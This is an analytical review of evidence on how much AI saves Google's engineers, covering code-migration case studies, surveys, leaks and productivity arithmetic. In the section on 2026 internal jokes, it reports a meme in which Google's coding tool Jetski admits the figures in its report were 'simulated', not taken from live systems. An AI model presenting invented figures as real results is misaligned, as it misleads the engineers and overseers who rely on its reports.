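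This method splits the work in a mixed changelist sensibly, but it doesn't measure how much of the submitted code the model wrote. If the model makes 100 edits and a developer undoes all of them, the method credits each with 100 edits, so the model's share is 50% even though nothing it wrote remains. Nikolov and colleagues say that people usually had to revert some of the model's changes. The method also ignores a developer's false starts, because it counts only the final version.

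The 2024 post gave a higher figure, with AI writing 80% of the modifications in submitted changelists. The two figures may differ largely because they count edits differently. The same post says that over 75% of the characters the model changed ended up in the monorepo. If developers undid a quarter of the model's edits in the 39 migrations, excluding both those edits and their reversals would raise the model's share from 69% to about 80%.

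The number of characters changed is also a poor measure of difficulty. Replacing the ticket number 1 with 10000000001L in a test takes 11 character edits and no thought, while the more important correction, changing 31 to 63 in the resale check, takes two.

### Where the model did well and badly

The best examples in the paper are edits that a fixed rule would probably have missed. In one test, the model changed an ID and the same number inside a database query that the code stored as plain text. In another, it replaced a function that generates random 32-bit numbers with the 64-bit version. When the system pointed it to three lines that all used one starting value, it changed that value instead of the lines. Nearly the same prompt worked for Java and C++.

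The model's mistakes were often pointless edits, such as reformatting code without changing it, adding comments that explained nothing, or changing code unrelated to the ID. It was weak in Dart, a programming language rare in its training data, and it couldn't process files longer than its input limit. Ziftci and colleagues note that later Gemini models accept much longer inputs.

Developers had to handle such hallucinations by hand. The paper says this work made up "25.55% of the code changes and 30.54% of the edits," but those are the totals for all human work, including work on overlong files and Dart code. Some of the human work was needed because the model's correct edits failed tests. Certain tests compare a program's output with a stored copy, called a golden, that someone has to update with a special tool. The system couldn't run these tools, so correct edits failed the tests. Correct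 edits also failed when a team's tests were already broken, and the developers then had to ask that team to repair them first.

The developers began with small IDs and made some edits by hand while they learned to use the system well, so the 69% probably understates what the same model could do for an experienced user.

### Where the 50% comes from

In interviews after the migrations, the three developers estimated that the system had cut total migration time by 50% compared with their earlier attempts. That would be a speed factor of 2. According to Nikolov and colleagues, the estimate includes the time for reviewing and submitting the changes, so it covers more than the time on task in Google's randomized trial.

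Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that nobody recorded the hours spent on the 39 migrations or on the earlier manual work. The developers had also helped shape the system with their feedback. One of them submitted only 54 of the 595 changelists, so the estimate depends mostly on the experience of the other two.

The manual migration is hard to use as a baseline. Migrating one ID took two years, but that is calendar time and includes a careful release, and the paper doesn't report the hours or changelists involved. If that ID was one of the larger ones, the developers had to mentally adjust for its size when comparing it with a group in which half the IDs needed seven changelists or fewer.

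The projection of hundreds of engineering years is hard to reconcile with the reported saving. Three people working full-time for twelve months is three years of work, so a 50% saving implies that the 39 migrations would have taken six years by hand. For both figures to be right, the 39 IDs must have been a small part of the whole effort, or the projection must have included a lot of work by the teams that own the code.

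The estimate is also a bit suspicious because it is such a round number. Nikolov and colleagues defined success for AI migrations as saving at least 50% of the time from start to finish. The estimate matches that target exactly, and the 2024 post had already reported the same figure. People who know the target may well give it as their estimate when they can't remember the details.

Ziftci and colleagues argue that the model's shares of changelists and edits support the estimate. This support is weak, because typing took up very little of the three developers' year. At four characters a second, a person could type all 93,574 edits in about six and a half hours, and the model's portion in four and a half. If the system saved half of the time, it did so by finding the right places, working out what to change and testing the result.

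Some of those savings don't need a language model. The developers praised the reference search even when they then made the changes by hand, and they considered the automatic tests a major improvement. Previously, they had to start the tests themselves and wait for the results to know whether a change was ready. A system with the same search and nightly tests, but no model, might have saved a good part of the 50%. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the contributions. They could have estimated the model's share by switching it off for a random subset of the 39 IDs and recording the hours.

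Developers can expect AI to save time when it actually slows them down, as happened to participants in METR's early-2025 trial (Rogelberg, 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*). However, those developers worked on varied tasks, while the ID migration repeats one small change hundreds of times, with tests to catch many of the errors. Nikolov and Taneja add that using AI greatly reduced communication between teams, since one engineer could generate all the changes. A real saving therefore seems likely, but the evidence can't distinguish a saving of 50% from one of 30% or 70%.

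### Review and release

The 595 changelists went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams, spread over 37 offices and 12 time zones. Each reviewer saw about two on average, so few of them can have had much practice at checking this kind of edit. It isn't clear whether the developers' estimate covers the reviewers' time or only their own. If it covers only their own, the time saved for Google as a whole could be smaller, because code owners still have to read the same number of changes. Nikolov and colleagues describe review and release as bottlenecks, and say the team sometimes slowed the work on purpose.

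The financial data company Bloomberg had a worse version of the same problem. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's teams merged only 729 of 2,333 AI-assisted pull requests for two low-priority migrations and made no decision on most of the others. The paper's estimate of the labour saved also comes from the people who built the system.

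Releasing the new code takes time because programs that exchange data don't all update at once. Protocol Buffers' *Proto Best Practices* advises developers to "almost never" change the type of a field, and warns that even a compatible change can be hard to release safely. Changing int32 to int64 is compatible in that new programs can read old data, but an old program keeps only the lowest 32 bits of a number too large for int32. If the ticket company updates its website before the scanners at the door, a scanner will read ticket 10,000,000,001 as 1,410,065,409, which may be someone else's ticket.

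Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (proto 3)* therefore recommends that programs write only numbers that fit into 32 bits until every program that reads the field has the new definition. The company would have to update everything that reads tickets, including the website and the scanners, before issuing the first large number. At Google, the two IDs with the most edits needed this kind of slow release because an error could have affected several teams. The system didn't automate any part of these releases.

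## Do other code migrations show similar savings?

Google has published time savings for only two other AI-assisted migrations. The estimated speedups range from 1.7x to about 9x, compared with the 2x estimated by the developers who migrated the integer IDs. Google has also described three more migrations, including a move to a new type of processor, without reporting how much time AI saved.

### Tests, dates and dead experiments

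*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* describes three migrations that reused the toolkit from the integer ID work. It is an experience report rather than a research study, so it doesn't compare the toolkit with other methods.

Another migration moved thousands of test files, belonging to a group of teams, from version 3 to version 4 of JUnit, a library for writing tests in Java. Converting a test mostly means changing its imports, detaching it from an old base class and adding labels. A person can do this easily, but there were too many odd cases for fixed rewriting rules, so the team gave the model roughly the steps that an engineer would follow. As in the ID migration, the model was a version of Gemini trained further on Google's code. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) calls it Gemini for Google.

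In three months the team migrated 5,359 files and changed more than 149,000 lines. About 87% of the AI-generated code entered the monorepo unchanged. In the ID migration, people left only 36% of the changelists as the model wrote them, but this measure is stricter because correcting a single character excludes the whole changelist.

The paper gives no time saving for JUnit, and the 87% can't be used as one. The three months don't measure AI's speed either, because the team limited weekly changes to what reviewers could handle. Suppose converting a file by hand takes ten minutes and reviewing it takes five. Even if AI converted every file instantly, the total time per file would fall only from 15 minutes to five, making the work three times as fast.

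Another team project replaced Joda-Time, an old Java library for dates and times, with Java's built-in java.time. Thousands of places in the monorepo still used the old library. Many parts of Joda-Time have a direct replacement, but Interval, which stores a start and an end, does not. Under Google's instructions, it is replaced with a range that must include the start and exclude the end. If the ticket company from the ID example sells tickets from 9:00 to 17:00 and its new range includes both ends, the new code will accept an order at exactly 17:00 that the old code refused.

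Migrating a function that returns a Joda-Time date also requires changing the code that calls it or inserting a conversion between the two libraries. The team used Kythe to group files that should change together, then gave the model a whole group at once so that its edits would be consistent.

Team leads compared some of the resulting changes with their experience of doing the work by hand. They estimated that AI saved about 89% of the time on small groups of files, a speed factor of about 9. When savings are this large, a small error in the estimate changes the factor a lot, since 85% would give 6.7 and 93% would give 14.

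The estimate also leaves out the hardest part of the migration, the very large groups, which needed careful ordering and coordination with reviewers. If small groups made up half of the manual work and AI saved nothing on the rest, the overall saving would be about 45%, or a speed factor of 1.8. The migration was still going on when the paper came out, and the paper doesn't report how many files had moved or what share of AI's edits people kept.

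Google also used AI to remove code left over from experiments on its products. Each experiment has a flag, a setting in the code that turns a new behaviour on or off. If the ticket company tests a new seat map and then gives it to everyone, the flag is always on, so engineers can delete it, along with the code and tests for the old map.

A rule-based tool already removed flags from C++ code, but it missed some cases and couldn't handle other languages. Finding a flag in the main code is easy because its name follows a known pattern. Tests often use a slightly different name, so the team has the model mark the matching variable with a comment, then runs the model again to delete everything that depends on the flag. The model did well on the main code but had trouble with tests that check several flags at once. For this clean-up, the paper doesn't report the number of flags, the share of edits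 kept or the time saved.

### Moving to Arm processors

Google's servers have mostly used x86 processors, and the company is adapting its software to also run on Arm processors, which use a different set of instructions. Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, studied 38,156 changelists from this work. By then, Google had moved about 30,000 of more than 100,000 software packages. A version of Gemini sorted the changelists into 16 categories. The table combines these into four groups and omits 17 changelists that fit no category.

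| Type of change | Changelists | Share of changelists | Share of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 378 | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Tests | 1,579 | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| Build, release and server configuration | 33,342 | 87.4% | 27.0% |
| Supporting work, such as tools and monitoring | 2,840 | 7.4% | 62.4% |

Modern compilers handle most of the translation, although the teams had expected to struggle with the program code. Build and release settings account for 84% of the changelists, and many of these add a single line to include Arm in releases. Supporting work's large share of the lines is misleading because it includes bulk edits, such as the deletion of an old 57,000-line tool.

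AI did very little of this work. Rosie, an older Google tool, produced 31,984 of the changelists. It splits one large change into many small ones and sends them for testing and review. Rosie works well when every project needs the same edit, but it can't respond to an unexpected error.

For those errors, Google built a coding agent called CogniPort. When a build or test fails on Arm, the agent edits the code and tries again until it succeeds or stops trying. Christopher and colleagues tested it by undoing 245 old changelists and having the agent fix the resulting failures. It succeeded in 30% of cases and did best on test fixes, code that differs between processors, and differences in how data is stored. It did worst on performance, test settings and memory ordering, though the researchers had few examples of these.

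Tests can miss some problems, such as errors in memory ordering. Suppose one part of the ticket company's program saves a ticket and then marks it as ready, while another part waits for the mark and then reads the ticket. On x86, the ticket becomes visible to the second part before the mark does. On Arm, the mark may become visible first, so the second part may try to read a ticket that isn't there yet, unless the programmer has explicitly required the right order. The error may occur only once in a million runs, so a bad repair can easily pass the tests.

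The 30% may be too high for this reason, and also because the agent worked in a repository that contained later fixes, which could have made its job easier. Rosie left roughly 2,800 changelists in the categories that CogniPort can handle. If the agent solved 30% of those, it would add about 850, or 2% of the total. These would be harder than the average changelist, so they could represent more than 2% of the labour, but Christopher and colleagues don't estimate the time saved.

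### The migration that ran six times faster

Pichai gave the best-known figure for a migration in the April 2026 speech in which he announced the 75% AI share of code. According to Capacity's *Google Cloud declares pilot era over*, he said agents with planning, orchestration and execution roles had completed a migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Semafor called such time comparisons "pretty impossible to fact-check."

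Google has since made it possible to check part of the claim. Two weeks after the speech, *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) identified the work as moving machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX. Both are frameworks, collections of code for building and training such models. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had already described the system in March.

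Layers of a TensorFlow model usually store their own changing values, while a JAX program has to pass those values around explicitly. The frameworks also have different defaults. For example, one common type of layer adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which defaults to 0.001 in TensorFlow and 0.00001 in Flax, the JAX library Google uses for these models. A translation that doesn't set the constant will build and run, but its results will differ from the original's.

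The system divides the work among three agents that use Gemini 3 Pro. A planner uses Kythe to find everything the old model depends on, then lists the steps, starting with parts that don't depend on anything still to be migrated. An orchestrator hands out a few steps at a time and decides what to do if one fails. A coder writes the JAX code, builds it and runs tests. The agents also receive written instructions called playbooks. Gemini derived the playbook for YouTube's models from two models that people had already migrated, with an engineer supervising.

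To estimate the saving, the researchers compared how long an expert took to migrate two production models by hand with how long an expert took to review and fix the agents' versions. The time fell from about 16 hours to two for one model, a speedup of 8 times, and from about 32 hours to five for the other, a speedup of 6.4 times. For small open-source models, experts estimated a speedup of only 1.7 times, because there was less manual work to save and someone still had to read the AI's code.

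Pichai's "six times" is presumably a cautious rounding of these results. If so, he was comparing the agents with migration by hand, which is how Google had done most of this work a year earlier. Google hasn't published the calculation behind his figure, the number of models it has migrated with the agents, or the total hours the migrations took.

The comparison covers only two models, and Nikolov and colleagues don't report whether people recorded their hours or recalled them later, or whether the same expert handled both versions. An expert who had already migrated a model by hand would find the AI version much easier to check. The two models may also be the ones the YouTube playbook was based on, since the playbook's models had human-made JAX versions and the timed models match none of the six in the paper's test set. If so, the agents worked from instructions based partly on the correct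 answers. However, the agents wrote tests for their code and the human experts had not, so the comparison undercounts what AI contributed.

The hours also seem to cover only part of a migration. Rogers and Ranganathan write that several months of an engineer's work can now shrink to a few weeks, followed by expert review, but 32 hours is only four working days. Google also expects that migrating thousands of models by hand would take hundreds of engineering years, while 3,000 models at 32 hours each would take only about 50 years.

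The timings may leave out the work that remains after the code is ready. They stop when the model can be trained, and Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge that developers then have to investigate unstable training and slow performance. If a full migration took 160 hours by hand, including 32 for the code, cutting those 32 hours to five would reduce the total to 133, making the whole migration only about 1.2 times as fast.

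The agents' code also needed substantial additions. In a separate test on six YouTube models, a Gemini-based judge checked the new code against a list of essential features for each model. The full system's code included 78% of the features on average, but only 62% for the two largest models. Code from a single agent without the planner or the specialised playbooks included 40%. All the code built successfully, so a successful build does not show that the model is complete.

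Rogers and Ranganathan write that the system mathematically verifies the equivalence of old and new layers by searching for the inputs on which they differ most. Such a search can find errors but can't prove that there are none. Nikolov and colleagues found numerical comparisons too difficult to use as their main quality measure for production models. Their paper couldn't account for subtle errors that might appear later, because many of the migrated models weren't yet in use when it was written.

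Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *T2J-BENCH*, tested how well agents do a similar job without an expert to finish it. Their benchmark has 63 migrations from PyTorch, another framework, to JAX. It runs the new code, compares its behaviour with the original's and gives a score from 0 to 1. The best standard agent scored 0.676, while known good solutions scored 0.980. An agent that repeatedly compared its work with the running PyTorch program reached 0.723. The agents' code often had the right structure but calculated or trained differently from the original. These agents had three hours per task and no playbooks from earlier migrations, so Google's system may well do better, but the scores are a reason to take expert review seriously.

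### The published savings as speed factors

| Migration | Speed factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Integer IDs | 2 | Estimates by three developers after 39 migrations |
| JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 | Not published | 87% of AI's code kept unchanged |
| Joda-Time to java.time | About 9, small groups of files only | Team leads' estimates for a set of changes |
| Removal of old flags | Not published | Description of the method |
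| x86 to Arm | Not published | Agent fixed 30% of 245 test cases |
| TensorFlow to JAX, small open-source models | 1.7 | Experts' estimates |
| TensorFlow to JAX, production models | 6.4 and 8 | Approximate hours for one model each |
| Pichai's example | 6 | Statement in a speech, probably based on the row above |

The highest factors come from the narrowest samples. None of the savings comes from a randomized comparison.

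### Why migrations suit AI

Still, it's plausible that AI really does save more time on migrations than on everyday programming. A migration repeats the same kind of edit across thousands of files, so an hour spent improving the instructions can help with all of them. The old program defines what the new one should do and often comes with tests, whereas an engineer who adds a feature first has to decide how it should behave. It's also clear when a migration is finished, for example when a search finds no more uses of JUnit 3.

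Repetitive edits are also easier for older tools, as in much of the Arm work, so migration by hand is not always the right baseline for measuring AI's savings. AI is most useful when the edits make the same kind of change but vary too much for fixed rules.

The published cases are probably among the favourable ones. Google looked for migrations that were large enough to justify the effort and where a language model would be useful. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* mentions several other migrations without giving results. A project that missed Google's target of a 50% saving would have made a less attractive case study.

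Google also has a model specialized for its own code, Gemini for Google. In a randomized experiment with 29,000 developers in September 2025, Kini and colleagues found that it needed 23% fewer iterations than the standard Gemini to do what developers asked. The experiment mainly covered coding agents in the editor, not migrations, but a company without such a model might save less on migrations.

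The speed factors don't include the time spent building the migration system. If the TensorFlow agents and playbooks took 1,000 hours to develop and saved 20 hours per model, Google would break even after 50 models. A company with thousands of models to migrate would save much more time than it spent, but a company with ten would lose time.

Some of Google's migrations had been stalled for years before the teams used AI. For these, the time saved is partly hypothetical, because nobody was about to do the work by hand. Finishing them still makes the code easier to maintain.

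## What do Google's engineers say about the tools?

When Google surveyed its software engineers in the third quarter of 2025, they said AI sped up every common kind of work they used it for. They also complained, for each kind, about having to check the results. Answers like these can suggest where time goes but can't show how many minutes AI saves.

### What 1,110 engineers wrote

One survey question asked engineers how AI tools had affected their development work over the previous three months. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey report an analysis of 1,110 written answers. They published it for DORA, a Google research programme that studies how organisations build and release software.

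The researchers read the answers for recurring ideas and grouped them, a method called thematic analysis. They also counted comments on each use of AI.

| Use of AI | Comments | Share of 1,110 |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | over 600 | at least 54% |
| Information seeking, code review, testing | over 150 each | at least 13.5% each |
| Debugging, prototyping, idea generation, writing documentation, refactoring, learning | over 50 each | at least 4.5% each |

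These counts add up to at least 1,350, so some answers must count towards more than one use. Baolin and Harvey warn that earlier survey questions may have prompted engineers to write about code generation, which could explain part of its lead.

For all ten uses, engineers mentioned faster work, time spent checking, and hallucinations (false output presented as fact). For seven of the ten, they also said AI helped them with things they didn't know. Worries about losing skills and about creating code that will need fixing later came up for only two uses each.

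Baolin and Harvey don't report how many comments expressed each theme. "Increased velocity" could have come up in five comments on testing or in a hundred, so readers can't tell whether satisfied engineers outnumber frustrated ones. Baolin and Harvey also don't give the survey's response rate or say how consistently the researchers classified the answers. Engineers with strong opinions may have been more likely to comment.

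### Three tensions

Baolin and Harvey describe three tensions, which concern speed, expertise and the step from prototype to finished product.

AI writes code quickly, but engineers then spend time checking it and rewording their instructions. One wrote of spending less time writing code and more "babysitting the AI". Reviewers may also have more to do, because they must still check a large changelist line by line. Suppose a change takes two hours to write by hand and half an hour to review. With AI, the author spends half an hour producing the code and 45 minutes checking it, saving 45 minutes. If the code is longer and now takes an hour to review, the team saves only 15 minutes. The author could truthfully report a large gain, and the 96-engineer trial would also have recorded a large gain, because it didn't include review.

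Baolin and Harvey illustrate developers' low trust in AI by citing the 30% of respondents who have little or no trust in the code it generates. This figure comes from DORA's 2025 survey of technology professionals, not from the 1,110 answers. The DORA survey is also the source for their statements that 90% use AI at work, that over 80% believe it has made them more productive, and that greater use of AI goes with faster but less stable software delivery.

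The tension over expertise arises because AI is especially useful in unfamiliar languages and old code, where engineers are least able to spot its mistakes. One engineer compared this to "the blind leading the blind". Baolin and Harvey add that engineers who don't work something out themselves may never learn it properly, and cite *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (Kam, Miller and colleagues, 2025). That study used a panel of experts to define what skilled developers do and know when they work with AI. Experts can identify a risk to skills this way, but measuring a decline requires tests over time.

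The third tension is that AI can produce a prototype almost immediately, but finishing it, which includes handling unusual cases and connecting to internal systems, can take more effort than building everything by hand. Engineers also lose time choosing among Google's many separate AI tools. However, an engineer who has built something only once, with AI, has to guess how long it would have taken without AI.

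Baolin and Harvey advise managers not to measure productivity by lines of accepted code, because AI easily inflates the count. Their advice also applies to the AI share of code that Google's executives announce.

### Trust in code completion

Google's researchers link trust in AI to productivity in *Fostering developers' trust in generative artificial intelligence* (Storer, DeBellis and colleagues, 2024). About three quarters of the developers they surveyed at Google said AI had made them more productive. Developers who often accepted AI suggestions submitted more changelists and spent less time looking for information than those who rarely accepted them, even after the researchers adjusted for job level, tenure and programming language.

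Storer and colleagues conclude that developers who trust AI more are more productive, but their comparison doesn't show that trust is the cause. An engineer doing routine work probably gets better suggestions, accepts more of them and finishes more changelists, whatever their opinion of AI. Storer and colleagues also advise companies to encourage AI use without forcing it. By 2026, according to press reports, Google required it for certain tasks.

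In *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion* (2024), Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues studied what makes engineers trust a suggestion. They interviewed 12 Google developers for an hour each, then analysed a million multi-line suggestions shown to 59,000 developers. They treated accepting a suggestion as a sign of trust.

| What developers said in interviews | What the logs showed |
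|---|---|
| Better suggestions earn more trust | 23% higher odds of acceptance for each standard deviation in the model's own quality score |
| Long suggestions are riskier | Odds about a fifth lower for the longest third, but also for the shortest third |
| It helps to know the language well | 31% higher odds for engineers with Google's style qualification in the language |
| Familiarity with the tool matters | 2% higher odds for each 100 or so suggestions seen before |
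| AI is less welcome in critical work | No significant effect of the task's priority |

Odds are the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number of rejected ones. If engineers normally accept 30% of suggestions, increasing the odds by 31% raises the acceptance rate to about 36%. In test files the odds were 21% lower, which would reduce a 30% acceptance rate to about 25%.

The logs support what engineers said in interviews about quality and language skills, but hardly support what they said about familiarity or critical work. Either the engineers misjudged what influences them or the logs measured something different. Brown and colleagues point out that priority in particular is a poor measure of how critical a task is, because an important new feature may have no urgent deadline.

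Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of trust. Engineers with the style qualification may accept more suggestions because the model learned from code that had passed style review, so its suggestions look right to them. Engineers in their first six months at Google also accepted slightly more than those with one to three years there, perhaps because they notice fewer mistakes. People also often delete a suggestion soon after accepting it, as the later Smart Paste study showed. Brown and colleagues didn't check for this.

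### Asking again

With Transform Code, engineers can also show dissatisfaction by repeating a request. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) studies four weeks of logs from January and February 2025. It includes only engineers who had used the feature at least the median of 24 times, so it leaves out people who tried the feature and gave up.

The table shows what engineers did next in the same part of the code, if they did anything there within ten minutes.

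| Next action | After rejecting an edit | After accepting one |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 33.5% | 28.7% |
| Delete | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Ask Transform Code again | 24.3% | 11.9% |
| Paste | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Cut | 3.1% | 5.1% |

Engineers seem to accept many edits as drafts to tidy up, since deleting was the most common action after acceptance. The percentages leave out cases in which engineers moved on, so they don't show that engineers delete something from a third of all accepted edits.

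Roughly 7% of about 100,000 requests repeated the previous instruction word for word on nearly the same lines of code. One engineer sent the same instruction 13 times. Repeating a request can help, because a model's output varies. Engineers who did change their wording usually changed very little. Nam and colleagues suggest an "economics of prompting", in which people weigh the effort of writing a better instruction against the chance that it will work. An engineer who can fix the code by hand in a minute has little reason to spend 40 seconds writing a careful instruction.

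They then examined 72 failed requests for which they knew the edit the engineer had wanted. Of these, 28 lacked a detail such as a name or a value, and 28 didn't say how to make the change (a request could have two problems). Less often, the goal was unclear, the model lacked background about the codebase, or the engineer hadn't said where to make the edit. For example, an engineer wrote "simplify this" about a loop, and the model produced simpler code that behaved differently.

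Better instructions would solve only part of the problem. When another model was shown the desired edits and rewrote the 72 instructions, Transform Code made the right edit for 43 of them. Some of the other 29 called for edits that are hard to describe in a short instruction, and for some, Transform Code's edit was arguably better than the engineer's own.

Nam and colleagues also built AutoPrompter, which improves an instruction without seeing the desired edit. It fixed about nine of 33 failed requests (27%). In the abstract, they call this a 27% improvement in correctness, but all 33 requests had already failed, so the improvement across all requests would be much smaller. They didn't measure whether it saved engineers time.

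### Jokes and complaints in 2026

Google chose which survey findings to publish. It doesn't choose what employees leak, but leaks tend to overrepresent discontented employees, since contented ones have little reason to contact a journalist.

In April 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge posted a claim from a friend, a long-serving technical director at Google, that the company was no further ahead with AI than most others. The friend said that a fifth of engineers used agents heavily and another fifth refused to use AI. Willison (2026) quotes the post and Google's reply, which disputed the claim and gave the figure of more than 40,000 weekly users of agentic coding. Yegge's numbers are second-hand, but Google's figure doesn't rule them out, because it counts someone who uses an agent once a week the same as someone who uses one all day.

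In June, 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* described jokes from Memegen, an internal message board. One, with over 400 upvotes, showed Jetski, Google's internal AI coding tool, admitting that the figures in its report were "simulated" and not taken from live systems. Another, with more than 160, contrasted the cheerful author of a huge AI-written changelist with its gloomy reviewers.

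The reporter saw dozens of such jokes, and one employee put the past year's total in the high hundreds or thousands. Even 400 votes for a joke would represent only 1% of 40,000 engineers, but many of the others may never have seen it, and some who voted may just have found it funny. The jokes are better evidence that specific problems exist, such as invented figures and overloaded reviewers, than of how many engineers have them.

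One employee told 404 Media that AI had relieved the bottleneck in writing code, but that tests, builds and human review now held up the work. The employee also described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", meaning to exaggerate how long a project would have taken without AI. This is a single anonymous account, and it doesn't concern the migrations that Google has written about. But several of the savings Google reported for those migrations are based on this kind of estimate, so even mild pressure could have inflated them.

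Google's spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encourages engineers to criticise its tools and uses their feedback to improve them. The spokesperson also said it was critical to keep "humans in the loop". According to a later note from 404 Media, quoted in Willison (2026), Google asked the publication to publish a new version without that line. Google says elsewhere that people still review AI-generated code, so the deletion doesn't necessarily mean the policy changed.

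### Doubts about Gemini 4 Argon

Bloomberg reported on 30 September 2026, the day Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon, that some employees doubted the model. According to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, people with direct knowledge of the work said Argon did well on benchmarks but struggled with some coding tasks when staff used it at work. Both can be true, because a benchmark usually sets a clear problem and checks the answer automatically, while everyday work can involve vague requests and code that no outsider has seen.

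Google denied that Argon was weak at coding (Schoon, 2026, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*). The company referred Bloomberg to Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, who had said the week before that he was encouraged by the model's performance. He was expressing confidence rather than reporting a test result. An employee familiar with the model's development was more specific, telling Bloomberg that Google had tested Gemini 4 rigorously and that it did not do badly on messy, real coding tasks.

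凤凰网科技 also reports that staff disagreed over whether Gemini had caught up with Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra. According to The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*, Bloomberg had earlier reported, citing ten current and former employees, that the next Gemini Pro was months late because its coding fell short of internal goals.

None of these accounts includes a number of tasks, a failure rate or a time. Pichai's later statement that rollbacks had fallen doesn't settle the dispute either, because he was comparing Google with its own recent past, while many of the sceptics were comparing Argon with its rivals.

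## How much faster does engineering as a whole become?

In June 2025 Pichai estimated that AI had made engineering across Google about 10% faster. The 96-engineer trial implies a 27% gain in speed on its task. Both numbers could be right, because engineers spend much of the week on work that wasn't part of the trial.

### How a saving on coding shrinks

The calculation for build repairs also works for a whole working week. If coding takes a fraction f of the week, AI cuts coding time by a fraction r, and everything else takes as long as before, the total saving is f × r and

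speed factor = 1/(1 − f × r)

An engineer who codes for 12 hours of a 40-hour week has f = 0.3. Saving 21% of those 12 hours frees about 2.5 hours, or 6.3% of the week, which gives a speed factor of 1.07.

Google doesn't seem to have published f for its own engineers, and figures from elsewhere vary widely, mainly because studies define coding differently. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper about giving AI agents a company's internal knowledge, cites a study in which 484 Microsoft developers spent 11% of the week coding. It also cites a figure of over 60% that includes debugging and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports that 21 developers spent 29% of a regular week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests.

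| What counts as coding | f | Week saved if AI cuts coding by 21% | Speed factor | Speed factor if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active coding, Microsoft | 11% | 2.3% | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Writing code, 21 developers | 29% | 6.1% | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| Writing, debugging and running tests, same 21 | 53% | 11.2% | 1.13 | 2.14 |
| Broad definition | 60% | 12.6% | 1.14 | 2.50 |

The 53% figure best matches Google's trial, which timed searching, typing, debugging and testing together. Applying the trial's 21% saving to Microsoft's 11% would count the saving on only a small part of that work. Even 53% may be a little low, since it leaves out time spent searching for and reading code. Another study that *Knowledge Activation* cites followed 78 professionals for 3,148 working hours and found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding programs.

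Based on the trial, 1.13 is therefore a reasonable but very uncertain estimate of the speed factor for a working week. With f at 53%, the trial's 95% interval gives factors from 0.98 to 1.27. The calculation also assumes that AI helps as much with other coding as it did with one well-defined logging service.

### Pichai's 10%

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai called the increase in engineering velocity due to AI "the most important metric" and estimated that it was now 10% across the company. He gave the 30% share of code in the same answer, but stressed that velocity and the AI share of code were different things.

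He called velocity a "tough measure" that Google "rigorously" tried to measure, but he didn't define it or say what Google had compared it with. Velocity could mean changelists per week, hours saved, or a combination of measures. He also gave no range of uncertainty. Most of Google's engineers already had AI tools by then, so the company must have had to estimate how fast they would have worked without them.

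A 10% gain in speed is at least plausible. If f is 53%, AI would have to cut coding time by 17%, slightly less than it did in the trial. If f is 29%, the cut would have to be 31%. With Microsoft's 11%, it would have to be 83%, which is hard to believe for the tools of early 2025. If AI also saved time outside coding, the required cuts would all be smaller.

Fridman said he felt about five times as productive with AI, and expected Google's productivity to rise further soon. He was describing programming he does on the side, which presumably involves few meetings and no queue of reviewers, so f is close to 1. An engineer with f at 53% who coded five times as fast would be only 1.74 times as fast overall.

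Pichai replied that 10% was already a "massive number" for an organization with tens of thousands of engineers. With 40,000 engineers, it would equal the output of 4,000 more. He still planned to hire more engineers the following year because AI was expanding what the company could do. He expected the next large gain to come from agents.

### Google's figures since then

Google hasn't updated the 10% figure in its later statements. In its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that engineers were directing autonomous agents and "building at a faster velocity," but gave no percentage.

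On the next call, Pichai said that a team working on Chrome was "on track" to deliver eight times faster by using AI for refactoring, taking three months instead of two years (Alphabet, 2026). This was a forecast for one team's project, and refactoring resembles the migrations on which Google has reported its largest savings. If refactoring took up 10% of engineers' time, doing all of it eight times as fast would make them about 1.1 times as fast overall.

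The most recent figure comes from the October 2026 call. Pichai said that in the past few weeks the Chrome, Ads and Search teams had used Gemini 4 Argon to deliver 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to NetEase's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The 35% covers three teams over a few weeks, and it seems to be relative to the period before Argon, when engineers already had other AI tools. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 10% gain, which was for the whole company and all use of AI.

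More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. If the teams completed 35% more work in the same hours, each piece took 26% less time. With f at 53% and no savings elsewhere, Argon would have had to cut coding time roughly in half, on top of whatever earlier tools saved. Agents may be able to do that on some projects, but part of the rise is probably longer code or smaller changelists.

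### Why METR found a slowdown

METR's trials are a useful outside check because METR doesn't sell coding tools. In the first trial, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Because every developer worked in both conditions, differences in skill mattered less than in Google's trial, and 16 people were enough for a fairly precise result.

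| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, summer 2024 | −21% | −40% to +3% | 1.27 |
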